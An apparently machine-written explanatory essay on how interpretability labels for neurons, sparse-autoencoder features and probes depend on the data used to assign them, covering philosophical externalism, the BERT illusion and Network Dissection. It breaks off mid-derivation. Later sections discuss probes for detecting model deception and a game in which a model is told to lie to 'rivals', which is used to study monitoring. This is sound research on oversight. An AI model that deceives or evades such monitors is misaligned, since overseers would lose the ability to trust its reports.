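# How the labels of interpretability features depend on the data used to assign them

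## Feature labels, the data behind them, and externalism

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that nobody designed to mean anything in particular. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does in terms of these internal quantities. Much of the work is labelling, in which researchers pick one quantity, look at the inputs on which it is high, and write a short description such as "mathematics" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

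A feature label based on newspaper articles may hold for newspaper articles but be wrong for computer code. A related but older and more general idea in philosophy is externalism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on things outside the system that has it. If externalism is true of people, it may also be true of neural networks. In that case, a label might fail in a new setting because the feature represents something different there, and not because the labeller was hasty.

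### Units inside a network

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers at each layer are the model's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a recursion. The activations at layer zero are the input, $a^{(0)} = x$, and every later layer applies its own function to the activations of the layer before it, $a^{(l)} = g_l(a^{(l-1)})$. Training sets the weights inside each $g_l$. The weights don't change after training, so the same text always gives the same activations.

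Here a unit is any function $f(x)$ that gives a number for each input. In a language model, $x$ is usually a token together with the text before it, so a unit has a value at every position in a passage. The simplest unit is a neuron, a single entry in a layer's list of activations. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual neurons might stand for attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this picture came into question as models grew, and that many researchers now suppose a network spreads each attribute across many neurons. On that view, the unit of interest is a direction, given by a vector $w$ with one entry per neuron, and its value $f(x) = w \cdot a(x)$ is a weighted sum of the layer's activations $a(x)$.

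That leaves the problem of finding the right directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way of looking for them. It is a small second network that takes the activations $a$ of some layer, rewrites them as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from that list. In the version that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, set out,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

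The left-hand formula is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the list $z$ is the sparse code. The right-hand formula is the decoder, which adds up a few stored directions, one for each non-zero entry of $z$. Training favors both a close copy $\hat{a}$ and a sparse $z$, and typically fewer than 1% of the entries are non-zero on any input. Each entry $z_i$ is a unit, which researchers call a feature.

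Typical autoencoders have between about 16,000 and 260,000 features, though some are far larger. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses one with 34 million features, which Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly a hundred features were active at a time, and just under half of the features seemed interpretable. The most famous feature was highly active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, though other bridges could also activate it. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model began to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively.

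With a probe, the researcher chooses the property first, collects inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, and fits a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to separate the two sets using only the activations. The result is again a direction, plus an offset: $f(x) = w \cdot a(x) + b$. In one case that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and fitted probes that could identify the state of the board, such as whether a black tile lay on square e4. When they changed the activation pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

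An autoencoder produces units that someone then has to label, whereas a probe is fitted to find a unit for a label chosen in advance. In both cases, a set of examples links the unit to its label.

### Two claims behind one label

A label is a short description of what a unit responds to or represents. Kim and colleagues illustrate how a feature gets one. If it activates strongly on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", a reader will label it "mathematics". If it activates strongly on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the reader will write something about typos. Inputs that strongly activate a unit and serve as evidence for its label are called its activating examples. There are too many features for people to read through, so researchers leave most of the writing and scoring of labels to language models, a practice known as automated interpretation. The optimisation that produces features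 uses no descriptions, so researchers can check a label only against the unit's behaviour and any role it plays in the network.

Someone who labels a feature "mathematics" may be making an activation claim, that $f(x)$ is high when the text is about mathematics and low when it is not. Or they may be making a representation claim, that the feature stands for mathematics in something like the way the word does. The activation claim is about a function, and anyone with the model and enough text can check it. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers move from the activation claim to the representation claim. They point out that a good automated label supports the conclusion that the description predicts when the feature activates on held-out text. Researchers then report that the feature corresponds to the concept in the description, which does not follow.

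Chalmers gives the example of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic, that is, flattering its user. "Sycophancy" may well be a true label in the activation sense. But a person can flatter without having the concept of flattery, and the same could hold for a model. The feature would then mark a disposition of the system without representing anything about sycophancy.

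Engineers use the word "representation" loosely, for any internal encoding that is useful to the model. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, contrast this with the philosophers' use, which usually requires a state to play the right kind of role in the system as well as track some feature of the world. Williams and colleagues describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that two models can arrange their internal states in similar patterns without being sensitive to the same property of the input, so a correspondence between states and part of the world does not establish that the states represent it.

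Interventions like the one on the Othello network help because they show that later computation uses the unit. But in Joshi and colleagues' running example, which concerns a model's refusal of harmful requests, an intervention that induces refusal supports a conclusion only about the conditions the researchers tested. It doesn't establish whether the effect extends to new kinds of prompts.

The word "feature" makes the two claims easy to confuse. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an online essay by a philosopher, collects passages from well-known interpretability papers in which features are sometimes things inside the network ("connected by weights") and sometimes things in the world, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers call the internal item that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On this distinction, an SAE feature is at most a vehicle, and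 the representation claim is about its content.

### Three bodies of data

Suppose a team studies a model trained on a wide range of web text. The team runs it on a large collection of recipes, finds a unit that activates most strongly on "cayenne", "wasabi" and "chilli oil", and labels the unit "spicy food". A colleague later runs the same model on notes from a neurology clinic, and the unit activates most strongly on "burning sensation in both feet".

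The recipes are the labelling data, the inputs from which the team derived the label, which many papers call the probing dataset. The web text, along with any feedback the developer used to adjust the model's behaviour, is the training environment, which shaped the weights. The clinic notes are test data, used to check a finished label. People easily confuse the three, partly because "the data" can mean any of them and partly because the same document can belong to more than one. The web text surely included clinical text, so the notes resemble text the model was trained on. But they differ in kind from everything the labellers read, and in that sense they are off-distribution for the label.

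*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes two ways test data can differ from a model's training data: covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes, and semantic shift, in which the right answer for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, changes. The distinction also applies to feature labels. Going from recipes to clinic notes is a covariate shift because the texts themselves are different.

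The labelling data do not affect a neuron itself. The neuron existed before the team used recipes to label it "spicy food", and it would have given the same high value on "burning sensation in both feet" that day. Only the team's knowledge depended on the recipes. With probes and autoencoders, data can also shape the features themselves. The examples used to fit a probe determine its direction, and an autoencoder has its own training text, which affects what features there are to label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a loop of common SAE failures that begins with this influence: the choice of dataset biases the set of features, people read too much into the features when they label them, weak checks let strong claims through, and those claims influence the next dataset.

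### Twin Earth, wide content and narrow content

Externalism owes much of its influence to a thought experiment in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth in nearly every detail, except that the liquid in its lakes and oceans is a different compound, which he calls XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst like water, and in 1750, when the story is set, chemists on neither planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and they are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. According to Putnam, when they use the word "water", Oscar₁ refers to H₂O and Oscar₂ to XYZ, even though their scientific communities would take about fifty years to discover this. Since the two men have the same internal states but refer to different things, internal states cannot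 fix reference by themselves.

Putnam argues that "water" did not cover both liquids even in 1750, because of how people use words for natural kinds. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Whether two samples are the same liquid has to be investigated, and the answer may contradict appearances. A speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been making a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

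The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes a flaw in the story. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar₂ cannot really be a duplicate of Oscar₁. Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. On a Twin Earth where the two words are switched, a molecule-for-molecule copy of him would use "elm" to refer to beeches.

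Tyler Burge and others extended Putnam's argument from words to thoughts. Oscar₁ believes that water is wet, while Oscar₂, who has never come across water, believes something else. Burge also argued that what a person believes can depend on their social surroundings. In his best-known example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis affects only joints. If the same man, internally unchanged, lived in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments generally, his belief would have a different content and might be true.

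Content externalism generalises from such cases, holding that the contents of at least some mental states depend on the environment as well as on what goes on inside the individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* borrows a comparison from Donald Davidson to show that this is not mystical. A mark on the skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it. The mark is still on the skin, but inspecting the skin alone may not reveal whether it is sunburn.

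Wide (or "broad") content depends on the environment in this way. The individual's intrinsic properties completely determine narrow content, so any exact duplicate must share it. Philosophers dispute whether narrow content exists. Burge and others doubt that the notion is useful, while Gabriel Segal and Tim Crane hold that the thought experiments fail and that ordinary content is already narrow. Others accept both kinds, partly because duplicates behave alike. Oscar₁ and Oscar₂ reach for the glass in the same way, so it seems that something they share should explain the reaching. Jerry Fodor proposed that they share a function from contexts to wide contents, which gives a content about water on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth. His critics answer that such a function is not true or false of anything, and so is not really content.

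Externalist arguments about people extend easily to machines. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that, on an externalist view, an interpreter could know a speaker's computational architecture completely and still be far from knowing what the speaker's words mean. Chalmers expects the same of AI systems if externalism is correct, though he thinks interpreters can often get by with a narrower description, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Internal duplicates, which Putnam had to imagine, are routine in this field because copying a network's weights produces one. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) raises some awkward questions, such as whether copies on computers of unequal power count as duplicates, or whether a database that the system consults is inside or outside it. The matter is simpler for a single unit, because two copies of the network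 with the same weights give the same $f(x)$ for the same $x$ wherever they run.

### A changed meaning or a bad guess

There are two possible explanations for the unit that the team labelled "spicy food". The simpler one is that the unit always responded to anything that burns, but the team guessed its label from recipes, which contain only one kind of burning. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. On this explanation, the clinic notes, like the magnet, revealed a difference that was already there, and more varied labelling data would have revealed it too.

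An externalist might instead say that a unit's content depends on its surroundings. "Spicy food" could then have been the right label among recipes and the wrong one in the clinic, with no change inside the network. The case would resemble that of the two Oscars, whose difference no test of the men themselves could reveal. More labelling data would not be the remedy, because a label that left out the environment would be incomplete however many examples it was based on.

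The comparison with Putnam's two planets is imperfect. The liquids on the planets differ chemically but look and taste the same, so nobody in 1750 could have told them apart, whereas recipes and clinic notes are plainly different inputs. A new setting also doesn't automatically bring a new meaning, since on Putnam's account a visitor from Earth who called XYZ "water" would be wrong. A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp*, an online dialogue about how internal states can be mistaken, describes a patch of brain that responds to horses and, one night, to a cow. The patch could be a broken horse detector or a working horse-or-cow-at-night detector, and the record of its responses isn't enough to tell which. The same uncertainty applies to every label that fails on new data, because the unit's meaning may have changed with its environment or the label may have been a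 bad guess from a narrow sample.

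## Labels written from a unit's strongest activations

Most labels come from a procedure like the one behind the "spicy food" example. Researchers make choices about data at every step, and a different choice can give the same unit a different label.

### From a corpus to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that later groups have adapted. It starts with 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of text for training language models, cut into 256-token passages. The choice of text and passage length affects which features can be labelled, because the labeller has no examples for a feature that never activates. In one set of autoencoders, with about 131,000 features for each layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of a layer's features never activated on the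 sample. The share fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the autoencoders. On the Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text that is closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% of features never activated, even with 256-token passages.

A unit has a value at every token, so to rank whole documents researchers usually keep the highest value in each one. If $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of document $x$ together with the text before it, and $S$ is the corpus, then

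$$m(x) = \max_t f(x_t), \qquad T_k(S) = \text{the } k \text{ documents in } S \text{ with the largest } m(x).$$

The simplest kind of label is a description of $T_k(S)$. The function $f$ stays the same whatever the corpus is, but $T_k(S)$ does not.

The alternative is to sample examples from the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues tried both methods on a feature connected with the word "buffer". From the strongest examples, the labelling model produced a label about things that separate or shield. From a wider sample, it gave a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and this label better predicted when the feature activates. The wider sample did worse on another feature, whose strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers. It led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which predicted the feature's activity hardly better than guessing.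 Many labellers still use only the strongest examples, though other researchers regard these alone as poor evidence. In image models, Network Dissection, a method for labelling neurons, conventionally uses only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that moving this threshold changed the kinds of label neurons received.

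Whole documents are too long to show, so researchers must choose how much of each one to keep. Paulo and colleagues show the labelling model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, and they expect this to produce poor labels for features that depend on longer stretches of text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) crop each document to a snippet around the token where the feature activates most strongly, and highlight every token above 10% of the feature's highest value. Cropping makes the pattern easier to see, but it can remove evidence of the text's source. For example, 32-token excerpts with "cayenne" in the middle may not reveal that they all come from recipes.

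Some labellers also see inputs that leave the unit inactive. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the labelling model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, and Dugan and colleagues include a group of inactive documents. Paulo and colleagues use inactive inputs only afterwards, to score the label. Random inactive excerpts are easy to collect but make weak contrasts, because most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text. A random inactive excerpt probably has nothing in common with the active ones, not even the word that activated the feature, so it can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in some contexts.

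Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used much closer contrasts to label attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a neuron that promotes the word "as", they took the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most, and divided them by whether a particular head had helped to activate the neuron. One group included prompts such as "will be available as early as", and the other included prompts such as "other kinds of work, such as". Since "as" was the next word in both groups, the label had to describe the phrase around it. For the "spicy food" unit, a similar contrast would have been a text about burning that doesn't mention food, and a collection of recipes contains few of those.

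Finally, a person or a language model writes the label. Paulo and colleagues instruct their labelling model to be concise and not to list several possible interpretations, so it gives only one even when the examples would support two. Dugan and colleagues allow at most 20 words. Short labels can be very coarse, even when people write them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, re-examines labels that people had written for 722 features and counts only 235 different ones, with 101 features labelled "plural nouns". Kim and colleagues point out that different language models often write contradictory labels for the same feature. One of the failures they look for is a label that leaves out a topic, domain or tone that the examples share. That omission must be hardest to notice when the whole corpus shares the same topic, because there are no examples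 without it to compare against.

### Neuron 221

The worry about corpora goes back to an experiment on BERT, a language model from 2018 that people mainly use to turn text into vectors. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the same unmodified model on four corpora:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering benchmark called QNLI
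- 203,736 entries from a random subset of English Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

The researchers treat each of these 624,712 texts as a sentence. For each one, they took 768 numbers from BERT's final layer, each the activation of one neuron. The numbers belong to a marker token that BERT adds to the start of every input, and researchers often use them as a summary of the whole sentence.

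The examples that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed across the three corpora. In the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the QNLI passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks in June 2006 about a new stadium for Everton or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, characters were taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A labeller who saw only one of these corpora could reasonably have chosen "song titles", "historical events" or something about producing an object, and would have had no reason to doubt the label.

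To find out how common this was, the researchers had annotators look at sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons or for one of 33 random directions, each a random weighted combination of all 768 numbers. Another 29 sets were ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

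Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns in the first two groups also covered more of the sentences, almost seven out of ten on average, compared with five in the random sets. So at least most of the patterns the annotators found in the top-activating sentences were real.

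Nothing in BERT's training singled out the random directions, yet their strongest examples were as easy to describe as those of the neurons. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore not evidence that a direction has any special role in the network, because almost any direction would have given one.

Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They got this figure by reading the annotations and merging those that seemed to mean the same thing, so a stricter or looser reader would have reached a different number. One set of sentences could also yield more than one pattern, so part of the variety may come from within a corpus rather than from the change of corpus. The samples were also small, with only 25 sets for neurons, or between five and eight per corpus. The experiment shows that the effect is common in BERT, but it doesn't give a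 precise rate.

### Why each corpus gave its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. The first is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its 768 activation values, and a two-dimensional map of the sentences showed a separate cluster for each corpus. If each corpus is pictured as a cloud of points and a neuron as an arrow, the neuron's top ten sentences in a corpus are the points in that cloud furthest along the arrow. The top Quora questions and the top sentences from novels can therefore lie far apart, in unrelated parts of the space.

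This explains why the patterns differ. Patterns appear at all because of the second source, which is that sentences close together in the space tend to resemble each other. If a dataset happens to have a cluster of questions about songs at its far edge along the direction, several of them will reach the top ten together. A reader will then see "song titles", although moving further along the direction from another starting point would not lead to more songs.

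Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a unit's ten top-activating sentences are just a local cluster. They compared the similarities among those sentences with the similarities between a top-activating sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. If the top ten is just a local cluster, the two sets of similarities should look alike. They made a histogram of each set and divided the area the histograms share by the total area they cover, so identical histograms score 1 and histograms with no overlap score 0. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from local clusters. The test better supports a weaker conclusion, because both averages are close to zero and the difference could be chance for each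 of the two Wikipedia corpora taken separately (p = 0.09 and p = 0.064). As they acknowledge, a high score can't by itself distinguish a local cluster from a concept that has a direction of its own. They rule out such a direction on other grounds, since a pattern that disappears in another corpus can't belong to the direction everywhere.

A small number of unusual sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. These outliers did not cause the whole effect, because the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% of sentences, and again when they left out 10%.

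The third source is the annotators. On the random sets, where there was usually nothing to find, the two annotators disagreed 38% of the time, compared with 8% for neurons. Some people also saw patterns much more readily than others, with one annotator reporting 23 patterns in 40 sets and another reporting 40 patterns in 25 sets. Human error of this kind probably explains some of the individual labels, but it can't explain the gap between 80% and 14%, because the same people judged all the sets without knowing which were which.

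### Concepts that hold in one corpus or in all

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept might be present in activation space. A **global concept** has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. If mathematics were a global concept, moving along its direction would lead to more mathematical sentences whether one began among novels or among Quora questions. A **dataset-level concept** has such a direction only within the region where one corpus lies. A **local concept** is a cluster. If mathematics were a local concept, sentences about it would sit near one another, but they would not become steadily more common in any direction.

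A label such as "mathematics" suggests a global concept. If the concept is dataset-level, the label is correct for the labelling data but unreliable elsewhere. A labeller who has only that data can't tell whether the concept is global or dataset-level.

To estimate how many directions are consistent across corpora, the researchers used the frequency of individual tokens as a rough proxy for concepts. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted how often a token appeared in each group. They called a neuron-token pair monotonic if the count always rose or always fell from one group to the next. In the Quora corpus, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. If the five counts were in random order, they would be monotonic in $2/5!$ of cases, or 1.7%. The researchers tested all 768 neurons with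 the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every corpus.

| Number of corpora | Pairs monotonic in all of them | Expected if the corpora were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7–29.6% | – |
| Two | 7.4–10.9% | 6.1–8.2% |
| Three | 3.0–4.2% | 1.7–2.2% |
| Four | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The middle column shows the published rates. The last column is the product of the single-corpus rates, which is the share we would expect if a pair's behaviour in one corpus were independent of its behaviour in another.

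Within any single corpus, about a quarter of the pairs look like evidence of a concept with a direction, many times more than expected by chance. Only about one in fourteen of these pairs still do in all four corpora. Someone who treated a steady trend in one corpus as a fact about the neuron would usually have been wrong.

The 1.9% should still be taken seriously, because it is almost four times the expected 0.5% and in most of these cases the frequency moved in the same direction in all four corpora. The 1.7% chance rate applies to a single corpus, so it should not be compared with the 1.9%. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that BERT has some global directions, but the tokens that most often behaved this way were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", not concepts like "song titles".

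QNLI and the Wikipedia sample share a source, and 10.9% of pairs were monotonic in both, compared with the 6.7% expected if monotonicity in one were independent of monotonicity in the other. For every other combination of two corpora, the overlap was only about a fifth higher than expected. Trends seem to carry over best between similar corpora, so it matters how much the labelling data differ from the test data.

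Even a real global direction may be hard to recognise from the ten sentences that activate it most strongly. Sentences usually involve several concepts at once, so these ten may share something besides the concept the direction encodes. A neuron may also combine several directions. If it combined ten equally, its top ten sentences might include one for each direction and show no pattern.

### From raw neurons to autoencoder features

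The BERT result has limits. It concerns one old model and mainly one layer, though an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same effect. A single vector for a whole sentence is coarser than the token-by-token values that labellers now use. Most importantly, the units were raw neurons and random directions, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely because raw neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked for replications with other models, individual tokens and images.

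One response is to label from a mixed corpus. Neo and colleagues take their prompts from the Pile and argue that this may let them avoid the illusion. They also chose neurons whose output promotes one particular word, which are more likely to behave consistently. All 50 sets of strongest prompts that they report include text from at least two of the Pile's component collections, and 37 include text from three to five. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

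The BERT data suggest that pooling two corpora could hide disagreement between them. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences from two corpora, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence in one top ten had a stronger activation than every sentence in the other, so the top ten from the pooled corpora would have come entirely from one of them. The labeller would have seen a single consistent pattern and missed the disagreement. A mixed corpus helps more if the labeller takes examples from each part separately, or from the whole range of activations.

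For autoencoder features, the closest thing to a replication is an experiment by Jiang and colleagues on two of Meta's Llama models. They took features whose labels were based on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and tested the same labels on 1,000 documents from each of three sources: the Pile, abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's replies to users' prompts. For 100 features per source, a language model judged which documents fitted the label, and the researchers compared its answers with the documents that had activated the feature. The scores were distributed similarly across the three sources, and Jiang and colleagues describe the features as "fairly robust to different domains".

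This is encouraging evidence against the idea that labels from one corpus generally fail in another. Still, the test was easier than the one BERT failed. The researchers sampled only features that were active in more than 10% of the documents, whereas the typical feature is rare, and a narrow corpus is most likely to mislead about rare features. The distribution of scores can also stay similar when some labels get worse in a new source and others get better. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels from each source, but they compared only the labels' scores, not their content. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that labels from RedPajama-v2 and from the Pile scored about equally well. Comparing scores can miss differences in content, since neuron 221 could have passed that test with three different labels, each accurate in its own corpus.

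Paulo and colleagues also labelled the features of an autoencoder with random, untrained weights. Using those labels to identify activating text gave a median accuracy of 54%, where chance is 50%, while labels for trained features reached 74%. The gap suggests that labels for trained features usually capture something that labels for random ones don't. In BERT, random directions had looked just as meaningful as the neurons, but the BERT annotators only had to see a pattern, whereas the autoencoder labels were tested on new examples.

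Whether a label still fits on new text matters most when people rely on the labels to make decisions. Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-generated writing from labelled features, so that a teacher or reviewer could see why it classified a text as it did. They wrote and scored the labels on the detector's training documents, then tested the detector on writing from other sources, where several versions did well. This shows that the features still help to separate human from machine writing, but they did not test whether the labels fit the new writing.

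### Pool tables and horses

Image models provide a clearer case because people have already marked what is in the pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They kept the network the same and labelled its neurons twice with Network Dissection, first using 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and then using 10,103 from Pascal.

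Network Dissection works by measuring overlap. For each image $x$, let $M(x)$ be the area where the neuron is highly active and $S(x, C)$ the area that people have marked as showing concept $C$. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{IoU}(C) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S(x, C)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x, C)|}.$$

The labelling data enter this formula twice. The sums run over its images, and $C$ can only be a concept that its annotators marked.

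Of the 123 neurons that received a label from both collections, about half got very different ones. The paper reports 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 257 was labeled "tent" with one collection and "bus" with the other. Other neurons got the same label from both or similar ones, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

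Neuron 239 may respond to both pool tables and horses, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons counted in the appendix responded strongly to both of their concepts. For the rest, at least one of the two labels fails the method's own standard when both concepts are tested the same way. That standard is low, since a score of 0.04 counts as a strong response. The "pool table" label scored 0.069, which is a poor fit even among the images that produced it. Some of these neurons may have no good one-word label, in which case each label is only the closest concept available in its collection.

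The collections differ in what they contain and how they show it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. These differences also affected explanations of the network's final decisions. The concepts that best predicted the answer "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the researchers used ADE20k, but plaything and road when they used Pascal.

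Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations hold only for images like the ones used to derive them, and they advise choosing labelling data that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they keep the network's internal features fixed, retrain only its last layer on the labelling images to reproduce the network's original answers, and measure how often it succeeds. It succeeded 75.7% of the time on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so neither was a close match. Better matches are hard to find because few large collections have the necessary annotations, and the study covers only one scene classifier. The advice also assumes that the training data are the right standard for a label, so it gives little help in predicting what a neuron will do on other images.

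The same two collections gave different results when the researchers started from the concept instead of the neuron. For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one linear probe on ADE20k and another on Pascal, then compared the directions of the two. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles, even though the probes could identify most of the concepts well in the collection they were fitted on.

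## Probes fitted where two descriptions always agree

The probes that Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted on two image collections shared their labels but pointed in almost unrelated directions. This can happen because the researcher chooses the property, such as "the statement is true", before the fitting examples decide the direction. Logistic regression, the usual fitting procedure, looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make

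$$\sigma(w \cdot a(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

close to 1 on the examples with the property and close to 0 on the others. The name of the property plays no part in the calculation. The procedure uses only the activations and a list of ones and zeros, and any other property that gave the same list would give the same probe.

A large model has thousands of activation values at each position, often more than there are fitting examples, so many directions can separate the two groups. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe for deception was fitted on role-played scenarios but meant for other settings, such as concealed insider trading. A search through the main directions of variation in the role-play activations found 8 to 15 that also worked in the new settings. When restricted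 to those directions, the probe did nearly as well in the new settings as a probe fitted there. The role-play examples were therefore compatible with a direction that generalises, but the search needed labelled examples from the new settings to find it.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every positive case above every negative one gives 1. A score of 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in reverse order.

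### An ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which two descriptions of a probe agree on all the examples used to fit it and disagree everywhere else. Each trial opens with an instruction that gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model must tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

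The model answers with a single letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change from trial to trial. In one trial, L stands for 0 and K for 1, so if the flag is 1, the model is supposed to answer K to an ally and L to a rival. Because the letters change, a probe that only detects which letter the model is about to write cannot be mistaken for a truth detector.

Suppose a researcher wants a truth probe and fits it on ally trials only. This is a natural choice because the model should be truthful on these trials, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no others. But on every ally trial the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so "the bit is 1" and "the prescribed answer is 1" give the same list of ones and zeros. Jayabahu uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases where two candidate labels agree on all the fitting data. It has the same form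 as the disjunction problem in philosophy.

A million more ally trials would not help, because the two labels would agree on those too. Unlike with a sample that is merely small, the researcher needs a different kind of trial, one where the labels disagree. The ally trials don't reveal this gap, because a probe can be perfect on held-out ally trials under either description.

### Why the two scores sum to one

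Let $t(x)$ be the true bit on trial $x$ and $p(x)$ the prescribed answer, so that $p = t$ on ally trials and $p = 1 - t$ on rival trials. On rival trials, a probe's accuracy against one label therefore determines its accuracy against the other. If one probe is fitted to $t$ and another to $p$, both on ally trials, the two fits use the same activations and the same labels, so they are the same calculation and give the same score $s(x)$.

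Now draw two rival trials at random, $X_1$ from those with true bit 1 and $X_0$ from those with true bit 0. Counting ties as half, the AUROC of $s$ as a truth probe is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P\big(s(X_1) > s(X_0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(X_1) = s(X_0)\big).$$

If the same score is taken as a measure of the prescribed answer, the positive cases are the trials whose true bit is 0, and $X_0$ and $X_1$ change places:

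$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P\big(s(X_0) > s(X_1)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(X_0) = s(X_1)\big).$$

One of the two scores must be higher, or they must be equal, so the probabilities cover every possibility and

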